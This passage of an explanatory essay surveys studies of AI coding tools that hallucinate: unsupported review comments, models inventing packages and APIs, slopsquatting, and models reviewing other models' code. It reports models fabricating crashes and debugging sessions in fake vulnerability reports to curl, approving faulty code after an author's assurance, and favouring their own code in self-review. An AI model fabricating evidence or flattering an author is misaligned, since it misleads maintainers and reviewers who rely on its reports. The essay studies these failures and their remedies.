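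Correct code can fail a generated test if the model invented the requirement being tested. For example, a model can write a test that expects no duplicates when the actual requirement allows them. Running the code can refute a false claim about what it does, but to catch an invented requirement, the tool or a person has to compare the test's expected output with the real one.

The four outcomes also leave out the case where both versions pass the tests but behave differently on some other input. The requirement may then be unclear, and the most useful comment is a question, such as "Should a repeated word appear twice?" A tool could post the input and both outputs and let the author choose.

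### Unsupported comments on real pull requests

Jin and Chen tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on small textbook exercises. In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) used real pull requests, 97 of them from 14 projects at the software company Atlassian. They ran Atlassian's review tool on these with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder. Researchers compared the 143 resulting comments with the diffs and found that 32 (22%) contained at least one claim the diff did not support.

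In the paper's example, a change made a program look up a user in the background instead of waiting for the answer. The review comment was a warning about SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, but the change didn't build or alter any query. The warning would suit many other pull requests, which makes it harder to recognise as false without reading the code.

A comment counted as hallucinated if any part of it went beyond the diff, so the 22% could include true warnings about neighbouring files and is not a false-alarm rate. It does show that newer models still made unsupported claims on professional code.

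The team also had models detect such comments. The best method had Gemini 3 Pro write an argument that a comment fitted the diff and then one that it didn't, match each claim to specific lines, and check whether the comment went beyond the change. This scored 0.85 on precision, recall and F1, which combines the other two. Asking Gemini only for a rating scored 0.82 on F1 and cost about a cent per comment.

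Those scores are somewhat suspect, because a single pass over the 32 hallucinated comments can't produce a recall of 0.85. Catching 27 of them gives 0.84, and catching 28 gives 0.88. The reported figure is probably an average that includes the supported comments too. In that case it equals accuracy, and a detector that approved every comment would score 0.78.

The results from daily use are also weak. Developers gave 557 comments a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 66% got a thumbs-up. Among the comments that Tantithamthavorn and colleagues' detectors approved, the share was 67–72%. Using the detectors as a filter would have hidden 35–47% of the comments that developers liked. Developers' ratings may not reflect whether a comment is true, but on this evidence a team would lose a lot of welcome feedback for a small rise in the share of comments that developers like.

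### Tying a complaint to a rule or a path

One way to address invented requirements is to give models the real ones. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this in *SGCR* (specification-grounded code review) at HiThink Research, a Chinese company, using 140 rules that its experienced Java developers had written about code quality, security, performance and the business itself. SGCR reviews each change in two ways.

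In the first route, several copies of a model check the code against the rules, and another model merges their findings. In the second, a model looks for problems without seeing the rules, because a model with a checklist may look only for what is on it. The system then searches for the rules most closely related to each suspected problem, and several models use those rules to decide whether the problem is real.

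Developers carried out 117 of SGCR's 279 suggestions (42%), compared with 55 of 248 (22%) from the same model without the rules. The rules-first route alone reached 37%, and the open search alone 29%. SGCR made slightly more suggestions than the plain model, so it didn't raise the rate by commenting less. But developers may follow a suggestion because it cites a company rule, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure how many real bugs either version missed.

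A narrower question can also help. Static analysis tools raise many false alarms too, and Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, used models to remove them at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Of 433 alarms about missing values, out-of-range accesses and division by zero, 328 were false, and each took a person 10–20 minutes to check. In the best methods, static analysis worked out the conditions that had to hold for the program to reach the suspect line, and the model judged whether they could all hold at once. These methods removed 94–98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real ones.

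So models can reject false reports of faults as well as produce them. At Tencent, the models had a specific claim to test and the relevant path through the code, whereas a model asked only whether code meets a requirement has to look for faults itself.

### Invented vulnerabilities at curl

The best-documented case of false reports outside a laboratory comes from curl, an open-source program and library for transferring data, with more than twenty billion installations. In April 2019, the project began paying for reports of security flaws. During 2025, it received a growing number of AI-generated reports of flaws that didn't exist.

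Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, examines a false AI-generated vulnerability report in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The supposedly faulty function was not in curl. The reporter's model had made up the debugging session, the crash and the contents of the processor's registers. A false comment on a five-line function takes a minute to dismiss, but an expert had to check the fake evidence in this report.

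According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg first required reporters to disclose any use of AI, but they stopped answering honestly after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only partly. The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, which *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) describes as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

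AI tools were already finding real flaws in curl by then. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg writes that he was surprised by the quality of a long list of findings from such tools, and describes another report, from September 2025, that proved to be a real vulnerability. According to his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), invented reports were no longer a problem by April 2026. Reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all with help from AI, and the project confirmed 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the flood.

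Better models may not explain all of the improvement, since the end of the payments also removed a reason to send in junk. But when Stenberg informally asked other projects, people from more than two dozen, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, described the same trend, which suggests that the improvement came from the tools.

The remaining false claims are milder, as two scans with Anthropic's tools show. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) reports the first, which used the model Claude Mythos, and Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports the second.

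| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bug | No fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The Mythos report on curl described five findings as "confirmed", but three of them were behaviour that curl's documentation already explained. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, almost none of which were false alarms.

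The November scan's precision was 11% counting only reports of vulnerabilities, and 91% counting reports of any real problem. The first figure is lower because the project had recently become stricter about which minor flaws count as vulnerabilities. One of the four wrong reports read the code as doing the opposite of what it does, and its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described. With a good test, Jin and Chen's filter would have caught this report because its fix breaks correct code.

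Stenberg (2026) adds in *ignore the slop* that models, like human reporters, are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, and that their reports are far too long. But the reports now often include a program that triggers the problem, so maintainers can check the claim by running it. Some of the findings are also serious. In his weekly letter *Daniel's week* (14 November 2026), Stenberg credits Anthropic with finding a recent high-severity flaw.

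The improvement has not reduced the maintainers' work. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the curl project moved reports of low and medium severity to its public issue tracker in October because its maintainers could no longer keep up. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours or days, and better reports take longer, although the fix is usually quick once the project has confirmed the problem.

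### Accepting bad code and rejecting good code

Over-correction and sycophancy may have the same cause, although they look like opposites. Models accept bad code when its author says it is clean, yet reject good code when someone asks for a fix. A model may do both because it treats the request as a hint about the expected answer. It would then need more evidence to report a fault after an author's assurance, and less after a request for repairs.

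In the code smell study by Fahad and colleagues, one small model, Qwen, made both errors. It reported Feature Envy far too often under neutral wording and never when the prompt said the code was clean. Jin and Chen's results also fit, because asking for a fix changed how strict Gemini and Claude were but left their d′ almost the same.

The threshold matters less as a model gets better at judging code. If d′ stays fixed and both kinds of code follow the usual bell curves, a reviewer that must catch 95% of defects will raise this many false alarms:

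| d′ | Correct code flagged |
|---|---|
| 1.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MBPP) | 63% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 1% |

A better prompt can only move the model to a different point on the same row. Moving to a lower row requires a better model, more relevant context or the ability to run the code. This may be why invented reports became less common at curl even though people had not changed.

Hints in the wording of a request may explain why a model becomes stricter or more lenient, but the task also affects which error is more common to begin with. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models judged whether programs had stated properties, such as always finishing. Although the models weren't told that the code was good, they missed 1,069 violations and raised only 148 false alarms. The most common cause was an input or path that the model hadn't considered.

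None of these experiments varied both the author's claim and the reviewer's task on current models. A team could do so by having a model review a set of correct and buggy changes under four requests. Each request would either include or omit "I've tested this and it's clean", and would ask either whether to approve the change or for faults and fixes. If the explanation is right, the model should miss the most defects when it is given the assurance and asked about approval, and raise the most false alarms when it is asked for faults and fixes without the assurance, while d′ should be about the same under all four requests.

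## Invented packages and interfaces

A model writing code can refer to code that doesn't exist, such as a library nobody has published or a function that a real library lacks.

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people published for reuse. Registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, store packages under unique names. When a developer types `pip install` and a name, the installer fetches whatever PyPI holds under that name. A package's programming interface (API) is the set of functions that other programs can call and the parameters each one accepts.

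Package names follow loose conventions, so a model can produce a plausible name whether or not a package with that name exists. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes a prompt that asked Llama 3.1 8B for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, a European weather forecasting centre. The model listed two real packages, cffi and iris, along with pyeawr and ecmwfr, which don't exist for Python, though ecmwfr is a real R package. A model that can't tell such names apart is unlikely to leave out the doubtful ones if its training rewarded guessing.

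### Counting invented names

The package hallucination rate is the share of package names in a model's answers that are invented. To measure it, researchers give the model programming tasks, extract the names from its install commands and import lines, and look each one up in the package registry. If the answers name 2,000 packages and 40 of them are not in the registry, the rate is 2%.

A low rate adds up over a project. If each name has a 2% chance of being invented, the chance that 20 names include at least one invention is

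1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. At 5% per name it is 64%. The calculation assumes that the names are independent and equally risky, which real ones are not. A project that uses 20 famous packages runs much less risk than one that needs 20 obscure ones.

The lookup is complicated because a package and the module inside it can have different names. For example, `import cv2` is correct Python, but the package to install is `opencv-python`. Other modules, such as `os` and `math`, come with Python and have no entry on PyPI. A careless count includes all of these as inventions. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that failing to account for Python's built-in modules raised the measured rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. The paper concludes that earlier work overstated the problem by as much,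 but this depends on how each study counted. A later study that reused the original prompts and extraction approach found no built-in modules among the names it had counted as invented.

### From 2024 to 2026

That original study, *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), appeared at USENIX Security in 2025. They used 16 models to generate 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The models produced 205,474 different nonexistent package names.

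According to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented packages and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases, the invented name reappeared in every run.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same 39,969 prompts and five newer models. The paper was first published in May, and a corrected version replaced all its figures in November. For the corrected version, Churilov checked each doubtful name against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented if no package had it when the model wrote it, even if someone registered it later.

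| Model | Invented, all names | Python | JavaScript | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

The last column is lower because the answers named fewer than one package on average. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per name and the lowest per answer, largely because it refused or gave no usable code on 31.5% of the prompts. It ran with minimal reasoning, which may also have affected its rate.

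Churilov concludes that leading models now perform about as well as the best commercial models of 2024, and that open models have caught up. But he tested only one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, which is far larger than most open models of 2024. Small open models still do badly. The eight that Djire and colleagues tested, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, invented between 16% and 48% of names. Compressing a small model to save memory can make it worse. In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested install commands for the language Go. Storing a tiny Qwen model's weights in 4 bits raised its hallucination rate on one set of tasks from 54% to 99%, though one larger Qwen model improved on another set, from 34% to 10%.

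Commercial models may not have improved at all. Churilov removed correct import lines and other items counted by mistake, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The 2024 rates probably still include some of these mistakes. Before the corrections, the 2026 models scored between 4.6% and 6.1%, a range that includes the 2024 commercial average. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates misleadingly low.

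Queen and Zou list invented package names among the findings that still hold, but less strongly than before. The size of the drop depends on which earlier rate is used for comparison. Churilov's five rates average about 4.5%, which is 23% of the 2024 rate for all models (19.7%) but 86% of the rate for commercial models. These figures don't cover the stronger models released since April.

How often invented packages appear depends more on the task than on the model. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) tested six models on 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark that mostly needs well-known Python libraries. After correcting for import names that differ from package names, such as `cv2`, it found no invented packages in the 1,134 programs, including those written by CodeLlama 7B, a small model from 2023. In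 Churilov's experiment, invented names were about twice as common on prompts written by a model as on questions from the programmers' help site Stack Overflow. Developers may therefore never see an invented package in routine work but see them often when they need an obscure tool.

### Names that several models share

Churilov's five models together invented 2,282 different package names, including 104 that all five invented. Those 104 are 5% of the different names but account for 42% of the times a model named a nonexistent package. More than half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by one character.

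Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies make the same mistakes. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and the companies train their models on many of the same tutorials. Models also extend naming conventions too far. For example, `@ember/service` is a correct name in programs built with the Ember framework, but Ember ships that module as part of a larger package, so developers can't install it separately.

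Asking a second model whether a package exists is therefore a weak check if the model answers from memory. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a tool that passed a request to Llama 3.3 70B whenever Llama 3.1 8B kept naming suspicious packages. The larger model produced acceptable code in 14 of 85 cases and often repeated the smaller model's invented names. A model from another family might do better, but the 104 shared names suggest that the improvement would be limited.

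### Slopsquatting

If an outsider registers a package name that a model invented, the install command stops failing and fetches that person's code. Registering such names is called slopsquatting, after "AI slop" and typosquatting, the older practice of registering misspelled names. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a model recommends a package called `securehashlib` for protecting passwords. An attacker could publish a package under that name that appears to protect passwords but secretly sends them elsewhere. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

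Attackers benefit when models repeat an invented package name, because a name that appears once in a million answers is unlikely to trap anyone. The repeated names in the 2024 study and the 104 shared names are therefore the most worrying, though outsiders can't register all of them. The Ember names, for instance, belong to a part of npm that the Ember organisation controls.

Churilov found that outsiders registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) over about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers and defenders also reserve such names, so the 1.1% isn't a rate of attacks. If every invented name were equally likely to be registered, roughly one in 2,000 package names in the models' answers would lead to a package registered afterwards. But an attacker would choose the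 names that models invent most often, so the true exposure could be higher.

The list of shared names had been public by accident since the end of April, so Churilov could test whether publication attracts registrations. People registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. With so few registrations, the study could have missed a fairly large effect.

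Old malware is a related danger. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malicious packages before the registries removed them.

### When a name exists

A registry lookup shows only that somebody has published a package under a given name, not that the package is safe or is the intended one.

Raj and Sahu studied invented package names in small models that developers can run on their own computers. Their tool looks up each name on PyPI and, if it exists, checks the package's details, such as whether it lists any maintainers or links to a GitHub page. Over 385 runs, the tool flagged 179 of 823 names. Of these, 89 were not on PyPI. The other 90 existed but looked suspicious, so a lookup alone would have let them through.

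Half is probably too high an estimate of risky names. `pil` accounts for 36 of the 90 flags, and `PIL` is what a correct program imports after installing the image library Pillow. `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage` are also names that correct programs import, and they account for another 18. If the tool took these names from import lines, as seems likely, 54 of the 90 flags may be for correct code. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that they haven't checked whether every flagged package is really a poor imitation.

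Even so, those six names show how a correct program can lead to the wrong package. A developer who sees `import skimage` fail may type `pip install skimage`, though the library's package is `scikit-image`. The command can succeed but fetch a different package. A coding agent that guesses the package name from the import line can make the same mistake with no one supervising it.

### When the user supplies the name

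A developer can also misremember a library's name and ask for code that uses it. If the model accepts the wrong name, the result combines sycophancy and hallucination, since the model built on the user's false claim.

Djire and colleagues collected 1,000 invented package names each for Python and JavaScript and told models to install and use them. These are the Python results for four of the models, given as the share of packages in the answers that were invented. "Retrieval" means the researchers added matching registry entries to the prompt, and "self-check" means the model reviewed and revised its own answer up to five times.

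| Model | Ordinary request | User names an invented package | Same, with retrieval | Same, with self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.1% | 77.2% | 11.4% | 37.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4% | 65.6% | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 21.2% | 74.2% | 34.5% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 71.4% | 60.8% | 32.5% |

Models that scored well on ordinary prompts were hardly less likely to fail on the others. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ordinary prompts asked for recommendations, while the others gave an instruction, which the models followed.

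Larger models are less easily misled by prompts that name obscure or invented libraries, but not reliably so. Hillah and colleagues wrote 100 of these prompts, such as "Use the deeplog package for log anomaly detection". Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 100 programs, 24 imported a package that didn't exist, compared with 51 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's and 45 of CodeLlama 7B's. DeepSeek V4 Pro did no better than CodeLlama 7B, a much older and smaller model.

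Raj and Sahu got a more encouraging result from ten prompts with invented package names. Llama 3.1 8B used the requested name once, a similar name three times (such as `fastyaml` for `fastyamlparser`), and real packages six times. This is hard to reconcile with the 71.4% for the same model in the table. However, ten prompts are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and some of the names, like `smartocrpro`, sound made up.

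Accepting an unfamiliar package name can be reasonable, because the package may be newer than the model's training data or private to the developer's company. A model without tools should write the code and warn that it doesn't recognise the package. An agent with internet access can look the name up in the registry instead of relying on the user's word.

### Functions, parameters and versions

An invention inside a real library is harder to catch by name, because no central list covers every function in every version of every library. These examples show four ways it can go wrong:

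| Code | Problem | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `requests.get(url, retries=3)` in Python | The function has no `retries` parameter | The program stops with an error |
| `fetch(url, {timeout: 5000})` in JavaScript | The function has no `timeout` option | The program runs without a time limit |
| `table.append(row)` with pandas 2 | Earlier versions had this function, but version 2 removed it | The program stops with an error |
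| `pip install numpy==1.99` | The numpy project never released this version | The installation fails |

The second is the most dangerous. JavaScript's `fetch` ignores unsupported options, so the code looks right, runs without an error and waits far longer than five seconds for a slow server. A test would reveal this only if it used a slow server. A reviewer may also take the option as proof that the developer has dealt with slow connections.

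The pandas example is out of date rather than invented. The model may have learned it from thousands of correct programs, so it could assign it a high probability even though the code is wrong for the version the project uses.

In *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the software engineering researcher Michael Pradel says that hallucinations are much more likely at companies with private code, because models trained on public data lack information about that code. He adds that repairing the result can take a developer longer than writing the code by hand. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the evidence on packages, where obscure libraries cause most of the problems.

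### Remedies and their effects

The simplest remedy is to look up every package name before installing anything. A lookup takes almost no effort and catches every name that the registry lacks, but it can't catch an invented name that somebody has already registered.

Other remedies are meant to stop the model from writing an invented package name. Djire and colleagues compared seven such remedies on their eight small models. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared its method with further training on examples free of invented packages. The two studies used different tasks, so rates can be compared only within each study.

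| Remedy | Models | Invented names before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from the registry | Eight small models | 29.7% | 18.1% |
| Self-check | Eight small models | 29.7% | 25.6% |
| Always choosing the likeliest next token | Eight small models | 29.7% | 25.6% |
| Further training | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.1% | 2.7% |
| PackMonitor | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.1% | 0% |

Retrieval had the best average result in the first study, but on JavaScript it raised the hallucination rate for seven of the eight models, and by 12.7 points on average across all eight. Djire and colleagues suspect that the way they searched npm caused the increase. A team that adds retrieval should measure its effect in the team's own programming language before relying on it.

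The study also tested methods that change how a model picks each token. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reports that one of these methods reduced invented packages by up to 6.5% in Python. In the comparison by Djire and colleagues, the average rate of invented packages was higher with this method than with no remedy, mainly because it failed badly on the two DeepSeek models. On the other six models, it lowered the average from about 29% to 25%.

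Further training worked well but damaged the model. DeepSeek-Coder's score on the HumanEval exercises fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

Once a model writes an install command, PackMonitor blocks any token that can't lead to a package name on an approved list. In the experiment, this list contained all 706,618 packages on PyPI. If the list held only `requests`, `reportlab` and `rich`, a model that had written "re" could continue with "q" or "p" but not "s", and could end the name only when it was complete. The method added 7–28% to the time per answer and left HumanEval scores unchanged, which is unsurprising because those exercises don't involve installing anything.

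PackMonitor's design explains both its rate of zero and its limits. PackMonitor doesn't act on import lines, so a program can still import a package that doesn't exist. Blocking an invented name also forces the model to choose a real one, which may be the wrong package or a malicious one. Restricting the list to packages that the team has approved would reduce the risk of choosing a malicious one. The method requires control over how the model picks tokens, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

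Hillah and colleagues give each suspicious import a probability instead of a yes or no, without changing the model. A name missing from PyPI gets about 0.98, while a recently registered package with no named author gets about 0.30. A team could then block anything above 0.9 and have a person review anything else above 0.2. The high figure was about right, since 95.6% of the flags for missing names were correct. The researchers chose 0.30 as a starting guess. In the experiment it applied to only two packages, both registered within the previous six months and neither known to be malicious. All six models had used one of the two when a prompt mentioned it.

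Functions and parameters can be checked against the documentation or source code of the exact version that the project has installed, just as package names can be checked against a registry. An agent can open those files, and a type checker (a program that compares each call with the function's definition) can catch many invented parameters before the code runs. Putting the documentation in the prompt may not be enough, since retrieval has mixed results and a model can still write the wrong name when it has the right information. If a library silently ignores an option, a developer needs to test the behaviour itself, for example by sending a request to a server set to wait ten seconds before answering.

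## Models reviewing code written by models

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a media company for that profession, 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say …*). The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and stands to gain from worry about agents reviewing their own code.

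In the same survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Verifying the flags removes false alarms but can't reveal defects the tool missed. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach production.

### Why a self-review can fail

Suppose an agent writes a function that splits a bill and rounds each share to the nearest cent. Split three ways, $10.00 becomes three shares of $3.33, and a cent goes missing. The agent reviews its work and approves it. There are at least three possible reasons:

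- **Shared blind spots.** The model doesn't realise that rounded shares may not add up, so it misses the problem when reading the code, just as it did when writing it.
- **Self-preference.** The model could see the problem, but it is more lenient with code that looks like its own.
- **An inherited account.** The review takes place in the conversation where the agent already wrote "the shares add up to the total", and the model treats that as settled, much as it might believe a human author's assurance.

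Starting a new session removes the earlier conversation, but the model still has the same blind spots. A different model may not share those blind spots or the preference, but it has blind spots and preferences of its own. A test that adds up the three shares would expose the error in every case.

To tell the causes apart, researchers could give reviewers the same correct and defective programs and change one thing at a time:

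| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| New session with the writer's conversation, or without it | An inherited account |
| Writer's model reviews the original code, or the same code rewritten in another model's style | Self-preference |
| Writer's model or an equally capable different model, both reviewing the rewritten code | Shared blind spots |

The defects should be the writer's accidental mistakes. Errors that a model plants on purpose are a poor test of its blind spots, because it did not overlook them. The two models also need to be equally capable, or the stronger one will look more independent. None of the experiments below meets all these conditions.

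### Claude and GPT-5.5 review each other

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 medium and hard programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model solved problems without review, reviewed its own drafts and reviewed the other model's drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had to look for bugs, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, then output a complete program, which could be the original draft. A solution counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

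| Writer | Reviewer | Passed | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.44 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.38 |

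Review by a different model improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but Claude's drafts got worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed them. After correction for multiple tests, both gains on GPT-5.5's drafts were statistically significant, and the loss on Claude's drafts was barely significant (adjusted p = 0.046).

The final pass rate depended mostly on which model did the final review, at 90–91% for Claude and 83–85% for GPT-5.5, regardless of which model wrote the draft. This suggests that the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was a different model from the writer. Xiang and colleagues point out that earlier work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also found the largest gains when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's code. A reviewer that has the problem statement and must output a whole program can solve the problem again, so part of the gain may come from a second attempt rather than from finding faults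 in the first.

Some of the gain may come from fixing formatting rather than code. In one fix the researchers inspected, Claude only removed formatting marks around GPT-5.5's program that had stopped the evaluator from reading it. The paper doesn't count how many fixes were like this.

Some of the harmful reviews rewrote the program drastically. In one problem, Claude's working program kept a sorted list to find the median of a moving window of numbers. GPT-5.5 replaced the list with a heap, and the new program failed. In another, Claude broke its own correct solution by changing how it handled an optional digit. The prompt probably encouraged such changes, because it asked the reviewer to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and had no separate step for deciding whether to change anything. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to make that decision first, and to keep the writer's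 structure when in doubt. Jin and Chen found that asking for a fix increases false alarms, which is a reason to expect these instructions to help.

For these problems, a team with access to both models would have done best to let Claude write the code and skip the review. Claude alone passed more tests than any arrangement that started with a GPT-5.5 draft, at about half the cost of having Claude review GPT-5.5's work. Both models now have successors, and contest problems are self-contained, so these results don't show which company's model to choose today. The experiment is also weak evidence about reviewers that can run tests, which could have caught some of the broken rewrites.

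### A new session or a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* compares a model's reviews of its own work in the original conversation with its reviews in a new session and reviews by other models. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the study's 30 artifacts (ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean) and planted five errors in each. F1 (precision and recall combined) was 27.1% when Claude reviewed in the original conversation, 28.6% when it reviewed in a new session and 32.3% when GPT-5.4 reviewed. The new-session score did not differ significantly from either of the others. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a new session, so asking the same agent to "check again" looks like a poor use of money.

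On the ten pieces of code, Claude in a new session scored highest, at 40.7%, seeing only the code. GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% with only the code and 37.2% when it also saw the original request. Ten pieces of code are too few to establish a ranking, but the results don't support the idea that an outside model is automatically the better code reviewer.

The small gap between reviews in the original conversation and reviews in a new session is weak evidence that the conversation does no harm. The new session also hid the original request, so two things changed at once. Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation probably contained no mistaken defence of them. There are also problems with the records. The author excluded one run of reviews because 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them, and couldn't check the other Claude reviews against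 raw output.

Other models raised a different kind of false alarm, claiming that real tools or features did not exist, which is the reverse of package hallucination. Of 1,995 unmatched findings by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models, a keyword search attributed 187 to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and 136 of these claimed that some tool or feature did not exist. This error is most likely when the model that wrote the code knows about newer software than the reviewer does. Checking a registry or documentation would settle many such complaints.

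### How much two reviewers miss together

Suppose 1,000 changes contain a defect, and each of two reviewers misses 200 of them. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of the 200 that the first one missed, so both miss 40, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same defects, both miss 200, and the second review adds nothing. For two reviewers that each miss a share m, the general formula is

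share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.2, the result is 4% for r = 0, 12% for r = 0.5 and 20% for r = 1.

The planted errors allow a rough estimate of r. Of the 150 errors, Claude in a new session found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Both missed 65, whereas two independent reviewers with the same scores would both have missed about 54, so r is about 0.31. If the two reviewers in the example had the same correlation, both would miss 9% of errors, and the second would still catch more than half of what the first missed.

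That pair found 57% of the errors, compared with 43% for two Claude reviews. Both figures come from the best of several pairings of runs. Mixed pairs found 45% to 57%, and Claude pairs found 30% to 43%. On the 29 artifacts with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52%, which wasn't significantly different from the mixed pair's 57%. Again, much of the apparent benefit of using a different model could come from adding a stronger one.

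Independence can also increase the number of false alarms. If each reviewer flags 30% of correct changes, two reviewers whose false alarms are independent will together flag 51% of them (1 − 0.7²). If the team acts only when both reviewers flag a change, that falls to 9%, but the share of defects missed rises to 36%. A second reviewer is therefore most useful where a missed defect would do serious damage, or where a test can quickly check each complaint.

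The most detailed measurements of shared errors in code come from models that write programs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models attempt 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then checked whether the remaining faulty programs failed the same further tests.

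If one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, they would share two failures on average by chance (4 × 5 / 10). Sharing four would be about 2.4 standard deviations above that. Across all pairs of programs, the average was 2.04 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance.

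The researchers also simulated voting, in which a group of programs passes a test if most of its members do. Voting in groups of five raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the expected gain. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. The best pair of models solved 97% of problems under voting, less than the 98% that the stronger of the two solved alone.

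The comparison with chance treats all tests as equally hard. If one test is harder than the rest, two programs can both fail it without sharing a misunderstanding. But when Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs, they often found the same root cause behind different failures. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged. A reviewer with the same misunderstanding would probably approve all of them, though the study didn't test reviewers.

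It is less clear whether better models make more independent errors. In the programs, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on multiple-choice questions, more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, as were models from the same developer. The two studies measured different things, and neither covers the leading models of late 2026. A team can measure the overlap for its own pair of reviewers by running both on past changes with known defects and counting those both miss.

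### Self-preference and deserved preference

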